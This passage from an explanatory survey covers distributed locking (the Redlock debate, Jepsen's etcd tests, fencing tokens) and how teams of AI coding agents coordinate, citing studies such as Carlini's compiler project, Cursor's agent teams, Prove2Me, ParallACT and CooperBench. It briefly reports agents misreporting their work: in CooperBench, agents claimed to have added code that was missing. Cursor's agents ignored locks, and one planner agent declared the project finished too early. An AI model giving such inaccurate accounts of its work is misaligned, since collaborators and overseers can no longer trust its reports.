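Sanfilippo (antirez, 2016) replied the next day. He showed that the last example fails, because A reads the clock again in step 3, after the answers arrive, and would see that its lease had run out. This check catches any delay before the second reading, whether in the network or in the agent. It doesn't help if A freezes after step 3. Sanfilippo accepted this but said that every lock with an expiry time has the same weakness.

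Sanfilippo only partly answered the objection about clocks. He argued that Redlock needs computers to measure durations with a limited error, which ordinary computers can do, and that administrators can avoid sudden clock changes. He agreed that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when someone resets the time, and said he would make the change within weeks. According to its documentation, Valkey, a later offshoot of Redis, still doesn't use a monotonic clock for expiry times, so a clock shift may give several programs the same lock. As an alternative to a waiting time after a restart, Sanfilippo suggested that servers save each lock to disk before confirming it, though this makes them slower.

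The argument over fencing tokens is harder to settle. Sanfilippo objected that people need locks mostly for resources that can't check anything, and that a resource that can resolve conflicting writes by itself hardly needs a strong lock. He added that Redlock's random values would work in place of the tokens, because an agent can write its value into the resource and later make its change only if that value is still there.

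Marking the file with random values would work in the valve example. A marks the file at second 0, B replaces the mark at second 30, and A's write fails at second 45 because its mark is gone. If A froze before marking the file, it could wake at second 45 and replace B's mark even though A's lease had expired. B's next write would then fail and B would have to start over, but no change would be silently lost as long as each agent reads the count after leaving its mark. The resource still has to check the mark and make the change in a single step, so this method also fails for a pump or an e-mail server.

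Kleppmann acknowledged that the reply made some good points but kept his conclusion. Sanfilippo's later guide, *The Redlock Algorithm*, comes close to that conclusion. The guide recommends fencing tokens for critical applications, and consensus-based systems such as etcd or ZooKeeper for anyone who needs absolute correctness.

### Tests of lock services

A consensus system doesn't by itself make its locks safe. *etcd 3.4.3* (2020), a report by the testing company Jepsen, examines etcd, one of the systems that Sanfilippo's guide recommends. etcd stores small amounts of important data on several machines, which use Raft to agree on every change. Jepsen ran it on five machines while cutting network connections, crashing and freezing machines, and setting clocks wrong by up to hundreds of seconds.

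In testing, the data store's reads, writes and changes to several items at once all behaved as if they had happened one at a time in a single order. The locks failed because two programs could hold the same lock at once, even when no machine or connection had a fault. With leases of one to three seconds, this generally happened within a few minutes.

Jepsen measured the damage by having five programs add elements to a shared set stored outside etcd. Each program took the lock, read the set, waited about a second and wrote the set back with one more element. The leases lasted two seconds, and Jepsen froze programs every five seconds. At the end, about 18% of the updates that had appeared to succeed were missing.

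These conditions were deliberately harsh. The work took up half the lease even when nothing went wrong, so the 18% is a poor guide to how often a 30-second lease would fail in normal use. Part of the trouble also came from a bug in etcd, which granted a lock to a waiting program without checking whether the program had lost its lease while it waited. The developers fixed this, and Jepsen expected the fix and longer leases to make failures rarer, but not to eliminate them. The remaining problem is the late write, which Raft cannot prevent because it has no control over what happens between the agent and the resource.

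Jepsen also tested a version that stored the shared set in etcd itself and applied each write only if the program's lock still existed. This version lost no updates. etcd performs the check and the write as one step, so no pause can fall between them. In their response, etcd's developers agreed that their locks guarantee exclusive access only inside etcd and only with such a check, and admitted that their documentation had shown unsafe examples.

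### What a failed lock costs

Kleppmann advises programmers to ask what would happen if a lock failed. Some locks only prevent duplicated effort, like those that stop two AI coding agents from picking the same task. If such a lock fails, a company pays a few cents for a repeated computation or a customer gets the same e-mail twice. Other locks protect correctness, and if one of them fails, a file may be corrupted or a patient may get the wrong drug dose.

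Suppose a lock fails once in 10,000 uses, and a company uses it for a million jobs. If each failure means repeating a job that costs five cents, the 100 failures cost five dollars. Running five servers and a consensus algorithm would cost far more, and Kleppmann recommends a single Redis server when the lock only prevents repeated work. If the same lock guards customer accounts, the company may end up with 100 wrong balances and no record of which ones are wrong.

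For the second kind, Jepsen recommends that the resource stay safe even without the lock, for example by checking fencing tokens. Sanfilippo said in 2016 that anyone with such a resource needs only a weak lock, to avoid most simultaneous attempts. He meant this as an objection to fencing, but it also describes a sensible way to combine fencing with a lock. The resource rejects outdated writes, and the weak lock keeps agents from wasting much work on writes that would be rejected.

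## Teams of coding agents that claim tasks

A lock that only has to stop agents from repeating each other's work can be very simple. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no manager and couldn't send each other messages. They shared a repository, a store of the project's files managed by the program git, and each worked on its own copy.

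1. An agent claims a task by adding a text file to a folder called current_tasks. The file's name describes the task, for example parse_if_statement.txt.
2. It sends the file to the shared repository. Git refuses changes from an outdated copy, so an agent that claims the same task a moment later has to fetch the newest version first. It then finds the other agent's file and picks a different task.
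3. The agent does the work, merges the others' changes into its copy, sends in the result and removes its claim.
4. A new session starts with an empty memory and looks for the next task.

The agents don't have to coordinate their timing, because git checks each claim when it arrives. But the method only works if two agents give the same task the same name. An agent that claimed "if_statement_parser" would not notice the claim above, so it helps that copies of a model tend to choose the same words. Carlini also doesn't mention an expiry time for claims. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop, and any claim it held would have stayed until another agent deleted the file.

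This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests. If 16 agents each picked one of 300 failing tests at random, they would cover 15.6 different tests on average, so they would rarely collide even without claims. But Claude usually took the next most obvious problem, which made the claims more useful. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to make it compile a different small program, such as the database SQLite.

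The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Carlini didn't run a comparison team without claims, so nobody knows how much duplicated effort the claims prevented. They didn't prevent all of it, because the agents often wrote functions that the compiler already had. Carlini assigned one agent to find and combine the duplicates.

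### Sixteen agents on one bug

The method broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel either works or it doesn't, so the agents no longer had a list of separate failures to choose from and could see only one task to claim. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini separated the work with the help of GCC, an established compiler that was known to handle the kernel correctly.

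1. A test program picks most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC. It compiles the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the bug isn't in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, the test program hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the faulty ones.

Each agent drew its own random selection, so the agents tended to find different bugs. Suppose Claude's compiler mishandled 20 files and each agent's search led to one of them at random. By the same calculation as for the failing tests, 16 agents would work on about 11 different files at a time, compared with one before. This method missed some bugs that appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and the agents had to search for such pairs separately.

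Carlini also used random sampling in the testing. Running every test took hours, so an agent could choose to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same but differed from other agents' samples, so an agent could detect when it had broken something while the group covered more of the tests. With independent samples of 10%, 16 agents together cover about 81% of the tests.

The random split needs a compiler that already works. A team writing a new kind of program would have no existing program to use in place of the unfinished parts.

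### Locks that agents forgot

Cursor, which makes programming tools, had much less success with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes a team of equal agents that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock was supposed to keep two agents from taking the same task.

Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Leases would have freed the forgotten locks, but they would not have stopped agents that ignored locks. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account, reports that more prompting didn't help either and that agents rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work.

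Even when the locking worked, 20 agents got only about as much done as two or three would have without waiting, so they lost roughly 85% to 90% of their time. The longer account puts the equivalent at one to three agents. This could happen if each agent needed the lock for a third of its working time, because three agents would be enough to keep the lock in constant use and the other 17 would add nothing.

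Carlini's agents used a separate file for each claim, so an agent working on one task didn't hold up agents that wanted other tasks. Git also enforced the claims, whereas Cursor's agents had to remember to use their lock. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but the two companies also used different models on different projects, and neither tried the other's method.

### Why checking afterwards was not enough

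Lin's team replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, so a write failed if the shared state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, and it reduced waiting. But the agents began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes, and they stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

Optimistic concurrency control prevents lost updates, but it doesn't affect which tasks agents choose, so a list of claims can be accurate and still contain only easy tasks. The agents may have had a reason to prefer easy tasks, since quicker changes are less likely to conflict. If other agents make a conflicting change to the same code once every two hours on average, at random times, a 15-minute change avoids conflict 88% of the time, but an eight-hour change does so only 2% of the time. Lin reports that the agents avoided contention and conflict,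 which fits this explanation, but gives no measurements of task size.

### Tasks from a planner

In the next designs, the agents that wrote the code no longer chose their own tasks. In the first of these, a planner wrote a plan, an executor gave workers their tasks, and a judge decided whether to start another round. Each round had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin's team then merged the planner and executor into one agent that worked continuously. This agent had too many jobs at once, and it paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early.

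The final design has three roles:

- A root planner is responsible for the whole project. It creates tasks but writes no code.
- A subplanner takes over one part of the project in the same way, and can pass smaller parts to further subplanners.
- A worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then reports back to the planner that requested it. It doesn't communicate with other workers.

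Each part of the project now has a single agent that decides what needs doing, so workers don't have to agree on anything among themselves. In a team of 300 equal agents, 44,850 pairs might need to coordinate, but a tree of 300 planners and workers has only 299 links. The planner is also responsible for the hard problems, since it has to find an agent to do them.

Lin's team had to loosen control in other places. They had added an integrator to check and combine all the workers' changes, but they removed it because hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it. They also stopped requiring the code to be free of errors after every change. That requirement had meant that a single typo could hold up the whole team of agents while many of them rushed to fix it and got in each other's way, much as Carlini's agents did on the Linux kernel. Lin's team now accepts a small, steady number of errors,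 which an agent can clean up before a release.

According to Lin, the system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, though this rate doesn't measure how much of the work was useful. Lin's team also revised its instructions to the agents along the way, so it is unclear from the account how much of the improvement came from the roles.

Anthropic tested coordination more directly by having teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based game for 12 hours. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the types of team to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive to assign the work. The games were all bad. The prompt made little difference, but the model mattered much more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code) but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos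 Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because their agents hardly touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing files.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin. An agent can ignore a role assigned in its prompt, but Cursor's system also gave each worker a single task and controlled where its report went.

Agents may need little coordination when the work consists of separate pieces. Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum to divide the search. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the team's discoveries were in places where the separate agents weren't told to look. In the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws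 turned up in both searches, so the two methods mostly complemented each other.

### Why locks need a record of finished work

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured the effect of claims by simulating teams with and without them. The agents were simple programs, not language models, and their tasks were entries in a fixed list with no code behind them. One group picked tasks freely, another had to lock a task before starting it, and a third used locks and also skipped any task that a shared record listed as finished. The table shows the results for 32 agents.

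| What the agents had | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

These averages imply that agents completed about 10.6 tasks per round without coordination and 10.7 with locks, counting repeats. With the record, they completed only 8, but none were repeats.

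Locks alone leave so much duplication because they only show which tasks agents are working on now. Suppose agent A locks task 5, finishes it and removes the lock. An hour later, agent B finds no lock on task 5 and does it again. A and B never worked on the task at the same time, which is all the lock guarantees.

A record solves this only if agents check it at the right moment. If B reads that task 5 is unfinished and only then waits for A's lock, it acts on a stale read. The safe order is:

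1. Take the lock.
2. Check the record.
3. If the task is unfinished, do it.
4. Enter the result in the record.
5. Release the lock.

The test results gave Carlini's agents a record of this kind without the agents having to set one up. Once an agent fixed a failing test and submitted its code, the test passed, so no other agent had a reason to work on it. Rewritten functions left no such record, which may be why that kind of duplication persisted.

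Sarkar built grite, the tool that manages the locks and the record in this test. The zero in the last row is nearly guaranteed by the test's design, because these programs always check the record and obey it. Grite's locks are only advisory, so language models could ignore them, as Cursor's agents sometimes ignored their lock. Sarkar hasn't yet measured how much that would matter. The 64% is more informative, because it shows that even perfectly obedient agents duplicate much of their work if they have only locks. The exact percentage depends on the length of the task list and the number of agents.

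Sarkar concludes that agents need both locks and a shared record. The simulation supports this only in part, because no group had the record without locks. Agents with only the record could still start the same task at the same time, but nobody knows how often they would.

If each agent saves the record as a whole file, one agent's save can overwrite another's update. Grite instead stores every change as a separate entry and combines the entries, so if two agents each add a label to the same task, it keeps both labels. But if both agents change the task's title, one title still replaces the other.

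### A graph of theorems

A shared record was also central to the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean code over 11 days. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine lines.

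The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by members of the Columbia group and their collaborators. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform divides a proof into tasks.

1. An agent posts the statement of a theorem without a proof. Nobody can change the statement afterwards.
2. Another agent proves the theorem, or submits a sketch, which is a proof that relies on smaller statements that may still be unproved. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them.
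3. Each unproved statement becomes a task of its own. An agent can work on it without loading the rest of the project.
4. When all the smaller statements have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

The links between theorems and smaller statements form a graph, which agents can query to find unproved statements that are ready to work on. A new agent can therefore find work in a project with thousands of parts without asking anyone.

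Prove2Me also tolerates delays well because a proved theorem stays proved. An agent with an outdated copy of the graph may prove a theorem again, but it won't build on a result that has since become false. The platform accepts several proofs of the same theorem, so two agents working on one statement waste effort but do no damage. The waterworks' valve count was more vulnerable to delays because each update made the old number wrong.

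A harder problem is that two agents may write the same theorem in different forms, so that neither can use the other's version even though both are correct. In Prove2Me, the person who starts a project chooses official versions of the most important intermediate statements, called milestones. Agents are also told to search the existing theorems, which all have plain-language descriptions, before adding a new one.

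An agent may also post a false statement, and others may waste time trying to prove it or build on it. In an earlier Prove2Me project, one agent's sketch relied on a statement that a second agent disproved, and the first agent then added the missing condition. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that in the Fermat project, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

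By the end, the agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used 29,511 of them, so only about 3% were unnecessary. This figure understates duplicated effort because it leaves out abandoned attempts and second proofs of the same statement.

The proof is certain because Lean checked it, but the explanation for the team's success rests on the accounts of Anthropic and the platform's developers. Tianyi Peng, who ran the project at Anthropic, is also one of those developers. He occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, which may have helped too. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models in their own smaller projects. To do that, they would have to give the same model the same theorem with and without the graph.

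### Thirty thousand agents without a graph

An earlier project at Meta suggests how much work a graph might save. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), about 30,000 Claude agents translated a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean in one week. The agents kept a to-do list as text files in the shared repository and often noted which tasks depended on others, but the system didn't use these notes to decide which agents to launch.

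Of the 29,691 agents in the log, 4,668 (16%) stopped because something else had to be finished first, and these agents used about 10% of all tokens. The system simply put their tasks back in the queue. Only 3,490 agents (12%) got their changes merged, although technical faults and restarts caused many of the other failures. Gloeckle and colleagues recommend using a dependency graph to set the order in which agents start.

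Agents working on three chapters also each wrote their own definition of the same mathematical object. When another agent wrote a shared version to replace them, the project temporarily had four. Two of the files later switched to the shared version. About 8,000 lines already depended on the third definition, so the agents kept it and proved that it was equivalent. A search before the first definition would have taken much less work than this repair.

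The agents also had to send all changes through a single queue, which caused some failures to lead to more failures. While a change waited, other agents altered the code, so the agent that submitted the change had to revise it and queue again. Agents that gave up added entries to the to-do list, and the system launched more agents to deal with those, which made the queue longer.

Stricter instructions brought back the problem Cursor had with its equal agents. When the agents had to document what was blocking them, many did little else, and no agent took responsibility for overall progress. The team still finished all 340 of its target theorems and definitions, so a graph isn't strictly necessary. But Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that a graph and other improvements could cut the cost of about $100,000 to between a third and a tenth of that.

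### A thousand agents and a database

In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof without Prove2Me. Martin describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The lead was told to split up the work, but the team had no ready-made system for doing so. It had a shared repository and an ordinary database, in which agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work.

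A database suits this job because, like etcd, it can check and change an entry in one step. It can enter an agent's name next to a task only if no other name is there, so two agents can't both claim the task. Unlike the lock on Cursor's shared file, this takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require the agent to release anything afterward. The database also holds the record of finished tasks, so an agent can check it and the claims at once.

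The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as in September but with at least ten times as many agents. It used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

However, Anthropic gave the agents a considerable head start by providing a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 intermediate steps), the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. The list served part of the graph's earlier purpose by dividing the proof into large pieces with one official wording for each. The model was also newer. The experiment therefore shows that a team can organize the remaining details with general-purpose tools, but not that it could have found the main division of the proof without help.

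## Two coding agents changing the same code

A list of claimed tasks keeps two agents off the same task, but two different tasks may still need changes to the same lines of code. This happens easily when the tasks come from different people. For example, one programmer asks an agent to make a sorting function ignore capitalization, and another asks a second agent to add an option for reverse order. Neither programmer knows about the other, and both agents rewrite the same line. One line can meet both requests, but each agent knows about only one of them.

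*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a test of this situation with 155 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Each task has a project and two requests, A and B, that a single program can satisfy. Request A comes from an existing test for coding agents. The researchers wrote request B for 27 tasks, and a language model wrote it for the other 128, in each case as something another developer might independently want.

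Agents that work at the same time each change their own copy of the code, and git then merges the copies by comparing them with the original. If only one agent changed a passage, git keeps that change. If both changed it in different ways, git reports a merge conflict and leaves the passage for someone else to resolve. This prevents a silent lost update, but git can't determine what the agents intended.

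### Edits that collide and parts that must fit

In 85 of the tasks, both requests need changes to the same code. One of these involves a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Request A is to make the function reject accented letters and the reserved words True, False and None in every version of Python. Request B is to add an option to accept several names joined by dots, such as foo.bar.

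When two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on this without knowing about each other, A's agent rewrote the check without the option, and B's agent added the option to the old check. Each version passed its own tests, but git reported a conflict. The joint solution is short. It splits the text at the dots, then applies A's new check to each piece. Opus found a joint solution when one agent had both requests and whenever two agents took turns, but never when they worked at the same time.

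In the other 70 tasks, each agent writes one part of something, and the parts must fit together. One task involves Vuls, a security scanner that turns descriptions of network devices into standard labels and looks them up in lists of known flaws. Agent A was asked to label the hardware of FortiSwitch, a type of switch. Agent B was asked to choose the software labels according to the hardware label, so its code had to look for exactly the label that A's code produced. Unaware of A, B wrote its own code for the hardware label, and the two changes overlapped.

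Mediratta and colleagues kept a colliding task only if separately written, correct solutions to A and B failed when combined mechanically. Unaware agents were therefore almost certain to do badly, and their success rate doesn't predict how often such failures occur in real projects. Comparisons between ways of working are more informative.

### Taking turns helped more than talking

The table shows Opus's results on 50 colliding tasks and 35 interface tasks. A task counts as a success only if the combined code passes the tests for both requests. Costs are relative to the cost of one agent with both requests. They assume that an output token costs five times as much as a new input token, and a reused input token costs a tenth as much as a new one.

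| How the agents worked | Colliding: success | Cost | Interface: success | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, free to send messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
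| The same, with a separate inbox for each agent | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Taking turns, A then B | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Taking turns, A, B, A, B | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

The drop from one agent to two unaware agents is statistically significant for both kinds of task. The gain from taking turns is significant for colliding tasks but narrowly misses significance for interface tasks (p = 0.065). Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and neither did then letting them message freely. But there were so few tasks that each one is worth two or three percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small benefit. Checkpoints with separate inboxes beat unaware work on colliding tasks (p = 0.04), but the researchers made 18 comparisons for colliding tasks alone, and about one in 20 would look this good by chance.

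Messages also cost more. The cost per working result is the cost divided by the success rate, and the unit is one run of a single agent given both requests. For colliding tasks, it is 1.6 for the single agent, 2.2 for one round of turns, 7.1 for free messaging and 7.3 for unaware agents.

The researchers repeated the test on all 155 tasks with three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They ran each model in two harnesses, which are programs that let a model read files and run commands. The next table gives the averages for these six configurations.

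| How the agents worked | Colliding tasks | Interface tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 60% | 72% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 19% | 53% |
| Two at once, told that the other exists | 19% | 58% |
| Two at once, free to send messages | 24% | 66% |
| Taking turns, A then B | 60% | 71% |

The main pattern seen with Opus holds in all six configurations. The drop for unaware agents is significant in all six on colliding tasks and in four on interface tasks. The gain from taking turns is significant in all six on both kinds of task. Together, the six configurations also provide enough data to show that messages help a little more than awareness alone.

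Agents that could exchange messages regained 13 of the 19 points lost on interface tasks, but only 5 of the 41 lost on colliding tasks. Mediratta and colleagues' conclusion that communication recovers only a small part of the lost performance therefore holds for colliding tasks but not for interface tasks. Agents can make two parts fit by agreeing on a name or a data format, but when their edits collide, they must settle on one piece of code and on who writes it.

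### An untested way to take turns

The researchers consider taking turns impractical for large groups, since each of 100 agents might have to wait for 99 others. But only agents whose changes overlap need to go one after the other. Two agents can start at the same time without knowing whether their changes will overlap. If git reports a conflict, the agent that submits second can redo its change on top of the first, as in optimistic concurrency control. Carlini's compiler agents already worked much like this, because they had to merge the other agents' changes before submitting their own.

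ParallACT doesn't test this kind of repair. When agents worked at the same time, the researchers tried applying both sets of edits, merging with git, and having a language model resolve the conflicts, and they counted a success if any of the three worked. The language model was tiny, with only half a billion parameters, but using it raised the average success rate for unaware agents on colliding tasks from 9% to 19% across the six configurations. A full-sized agent that could see both requests might do much better, since this is close to what the second agent does when two agents take turns.

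### Good halves that don't combine

The unaware agents usually did their own jobs well. On Opus's colliding tasks, A's half passed its own tests 68% of the time, B's half passed 92%, and at least one half passed 98%. Both halves therefore passed in 62% of tasks (68 + 92 − 98), the same as the single agent's success rate, but the combined code worked in only 16%.

The gap remains even when each agent's own code almost always works. When the researchers let each agent run the tests for its own request while it worked, each half passed 98% of the time, but the combined code worked in only 38% of tasks. A single agent that could run all the tests succeeded in 98% of tasks.

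Mediratta and colleagues also read Opus's failures. When a single agent failed, the code itself was nearly always wrong. When agents worked at the same time on colliding tasks, both halves were correct in 58% of the failures but could not be combined, and git reported a conflict in nearly all of those cases. In 53% of the failures on interface tasks, the two halves merged cleanly but used different names, arguments or data formats for the thing they shared.

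### Messages read too late

The agents in ParallACT had one command for sending a message and another for reading new ones. Most sent their first message before they edited anything, but they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of all messages were never read, mostly because they arrived after the recipient had finished. Only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit. The channel lost no messages, but an agent that needed an answer could not rely on getting one.

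On colliding tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the shared code, and 59% reached a definite agreement on names, formats or who would edit what. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict. Git accepts two changes to the same lines only if they are identical, so agents that write the same design with different variable names or quotation marks still get a conflict. Some agents avoided the contested code. In other runs, neither agent did the merge because each left it to the other.

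Agreeing on a design is therefore not enough if both agents then write the code for it. In another version, the researchers also gave each agent the other's request. In 85% of conversations about colliding tasks, the agents named one of them as the owner of the contested code. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth, and success rose to 56%, almost as high as for one agent with both requests. However, the cost rose to 2.74 times that of the single agent, and in 15% of conversations one agent did both jobs.

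This version made three additions to the ordinary messaging setup: each agent knew the other's request, both knew that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to hold afterwards, and both had a command to wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Agents with the ordinary messaging prompt also had a common goal, but they were told only that another agent had "a related requirement". The experiment can't show which of the three additions made the difference.

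The evidence for naming an owner is also limited. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time (25 of 41) and runs without one 29% (2 of 7), but with so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

### Promises in CooperBench

Agents in an earlier test did badly even though every message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt, so unread messages can't be the whole explanation. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a feature to the same program. The agents knew about each other and were prompted to agree on who would edit which lines. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

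GPT-5's success rate was 27.9% both with messages and without. Messages reduced conflicts, and after a plain git merge, 20% of pairs succeeded with messages compared with 14% without. But when the researchers then kept both agents' lines wherever there was a conflict, both groups rose to about 27%, so messages had mainly helped with conflicts that a mechanical rule could resolve as well.

Some agents failed to do what they had promised. One announced that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported adding it, but the merged program had no such check. Another promised to add two parameters to a function and confirmed that both were there. Only one was there, and the program crashed when a test used the other. The partners couldn't catch this because each agent worked on a separate copy of the code and knew about the other's copy only from its messages. Khatua and colleagues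 suggest that agents paste the code into their messages so that a partner can check it.

In other cases, an agent received its partner's plan and ignored it. One agent warned its partner not to add a certain text pattern because it was adding that pattern itself. The partner added it anyway, with a mistake, and the faulty version ended up in the merged program. The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to agents that acted as if the partner's announced work didn't exist, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

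Agents could also agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to write. Two agents had to add options to the function that groups items in Jinja, a tool for filling in web page templates. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers. One agent intended the function to ignore capitalization by default. The other reported the opposite default in a status message, and neither noticed the conflict.

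The Opus 4.8 agents in ParallACT seem to have communicated better. They mostly discussed the right code, and often tried to keep their agreements but failed. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is progress.

### Why the edit history made things worse

Agents that take turns don't need messages, because the second can read the first one's code, but they can still destroy each other's work. In 23% of handoffs on colliding tasks and 5% on interface tasks, the second Opus agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added. The first agent's request was satisfied in 37% of the runs where this happened and 73% of other runs.

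Mediratta and colleagues found that when agents could see from git's log what the other agent had changed, the share of handoffs with such an overwrite doubled from 15% to 30%. They had expected the log to make agents more careful. When agents had two turns each, the share of runs in which one restored its own deleted lines also rose with the log visible, from 15% to 39%.

The agents' transcripts suggest a reason. Without the log, an agent often treated the code it found as the program's existing behaviour and built on it. With the log, the agent saw that the same lines were another agent's recent edits. It found that they didn't satisfy its own request, took them for a failed attempt at its own task, and replaced them. The prompt made this mistake easy by omitting that the earlier agent had been working on a different request. The log also made old versions easy to restore. Agents used git's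 commands to do this in 31% of restorations with the log and 7% of those without it.

The effect on results was smaller than one might expect from these figures. For Opus, seeing the log lowered success on colliding tasks only from 54% to 50%, which could be chance. For the other six configurations, success fell from 60% to 53% on average. Nobody has tested a log that pairs each change with the request behind it, which would address the misunderstanding directly.

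### Merging that never fails

Software can avoid all merge conflicts by combining edits according to a fixed rule. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents wrote into one shared document instead of separate copies. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies become identical once they have received the same changes, in any order. If two agents insert text at the same place, the CRDT keeps both insertions and orders them by their identifying numbers.

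None of the 600 runs had a merge failure, but the design prevents such failures, and the agents worked in parallel in only half of the runs. The rule guarantees that every agent has the same text, not that the text is correct. Two agents can both define the same item, or one can pass a number to code that another wrote to handle strings.

Pugachev estimates that 5% to 10% of runs had such conflicts of meaning, based on an inspection of 60 runs. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, both higher than the overall estimate, so the true figure is unclear. Working in parallel made three of the six tasks 7% to 21% faster and the other three 29% to 39% slower. The agents wrote about two to three times as much code in the slower tasks, so the delay may not be due to coordination.

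Git can also merge edits without reporting a conflict when their combined behavior is wrong. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a shop's price list. Agent A speeds up the program by saving a copy of each price that a customer looks up, and changes the existing update function to delete the copy when the price changes. Agent B, who hasn't seen this, adds a function that updates many prices at once in the database. The edits don't overlap, so git merges them, but when B's function lowers a saved price from 100 to 80, a customer who looks it up still gets 100 because the function doesn't delete the copy.

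To measure this effect, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write code that used 12 real functions from Django, a toolkit for building websites, while a scripted change altered how those functions worked. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received an accurate description of the change, it repaired the code in 82% of runs. Agents can rarely describe a change accurately before they have finished it.

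### How often it happens

Researchers designed the tasks in all these tests to cause problems. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of real Django changes, and combining the changes caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs. But they used only pairs that merged cleanly, and people had already reviewed the original changes, so the worst conflicts had probably been removed.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to 2,807 projects between December 2024 and July 2025. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two of these requests were open at the same time. The researchers then took one such pair from each of several hundred projects and merged the two changes with git.

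Git reported a conflict for 19.8% of pairs of requests from the same agent product, such as two from OpenAI's Codex, and for 41.7% of pairs from different products. Only 0.5% of overlapping pairs came from different products. About 42% of the conflicts involved whole files rather than lines. Either one agent had deleted a file that the other changed, or both had created different files with the same name.

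Xu and colleagues call these rates a lower bound, because changes that merge cleanly can still conflict in meaning. But the rates may also be too high, because two open requests can be rival attempts at the same task, and the project's owner would accept only one. The sample also weights quiet and busy projects equally, although ten projects account for 91% of all overlapping pairs.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, compared agents' pull requests with the project's main code instead of with each other. Of 107,026 requests, 27.7% had a conflict. The sample contains only unmerged requests, and a conflict is one reason not to merge, so this rate doesn't apply to all agent work. About 10% of the smallest requests, which changed around two lines, had a conflict, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed around 25.

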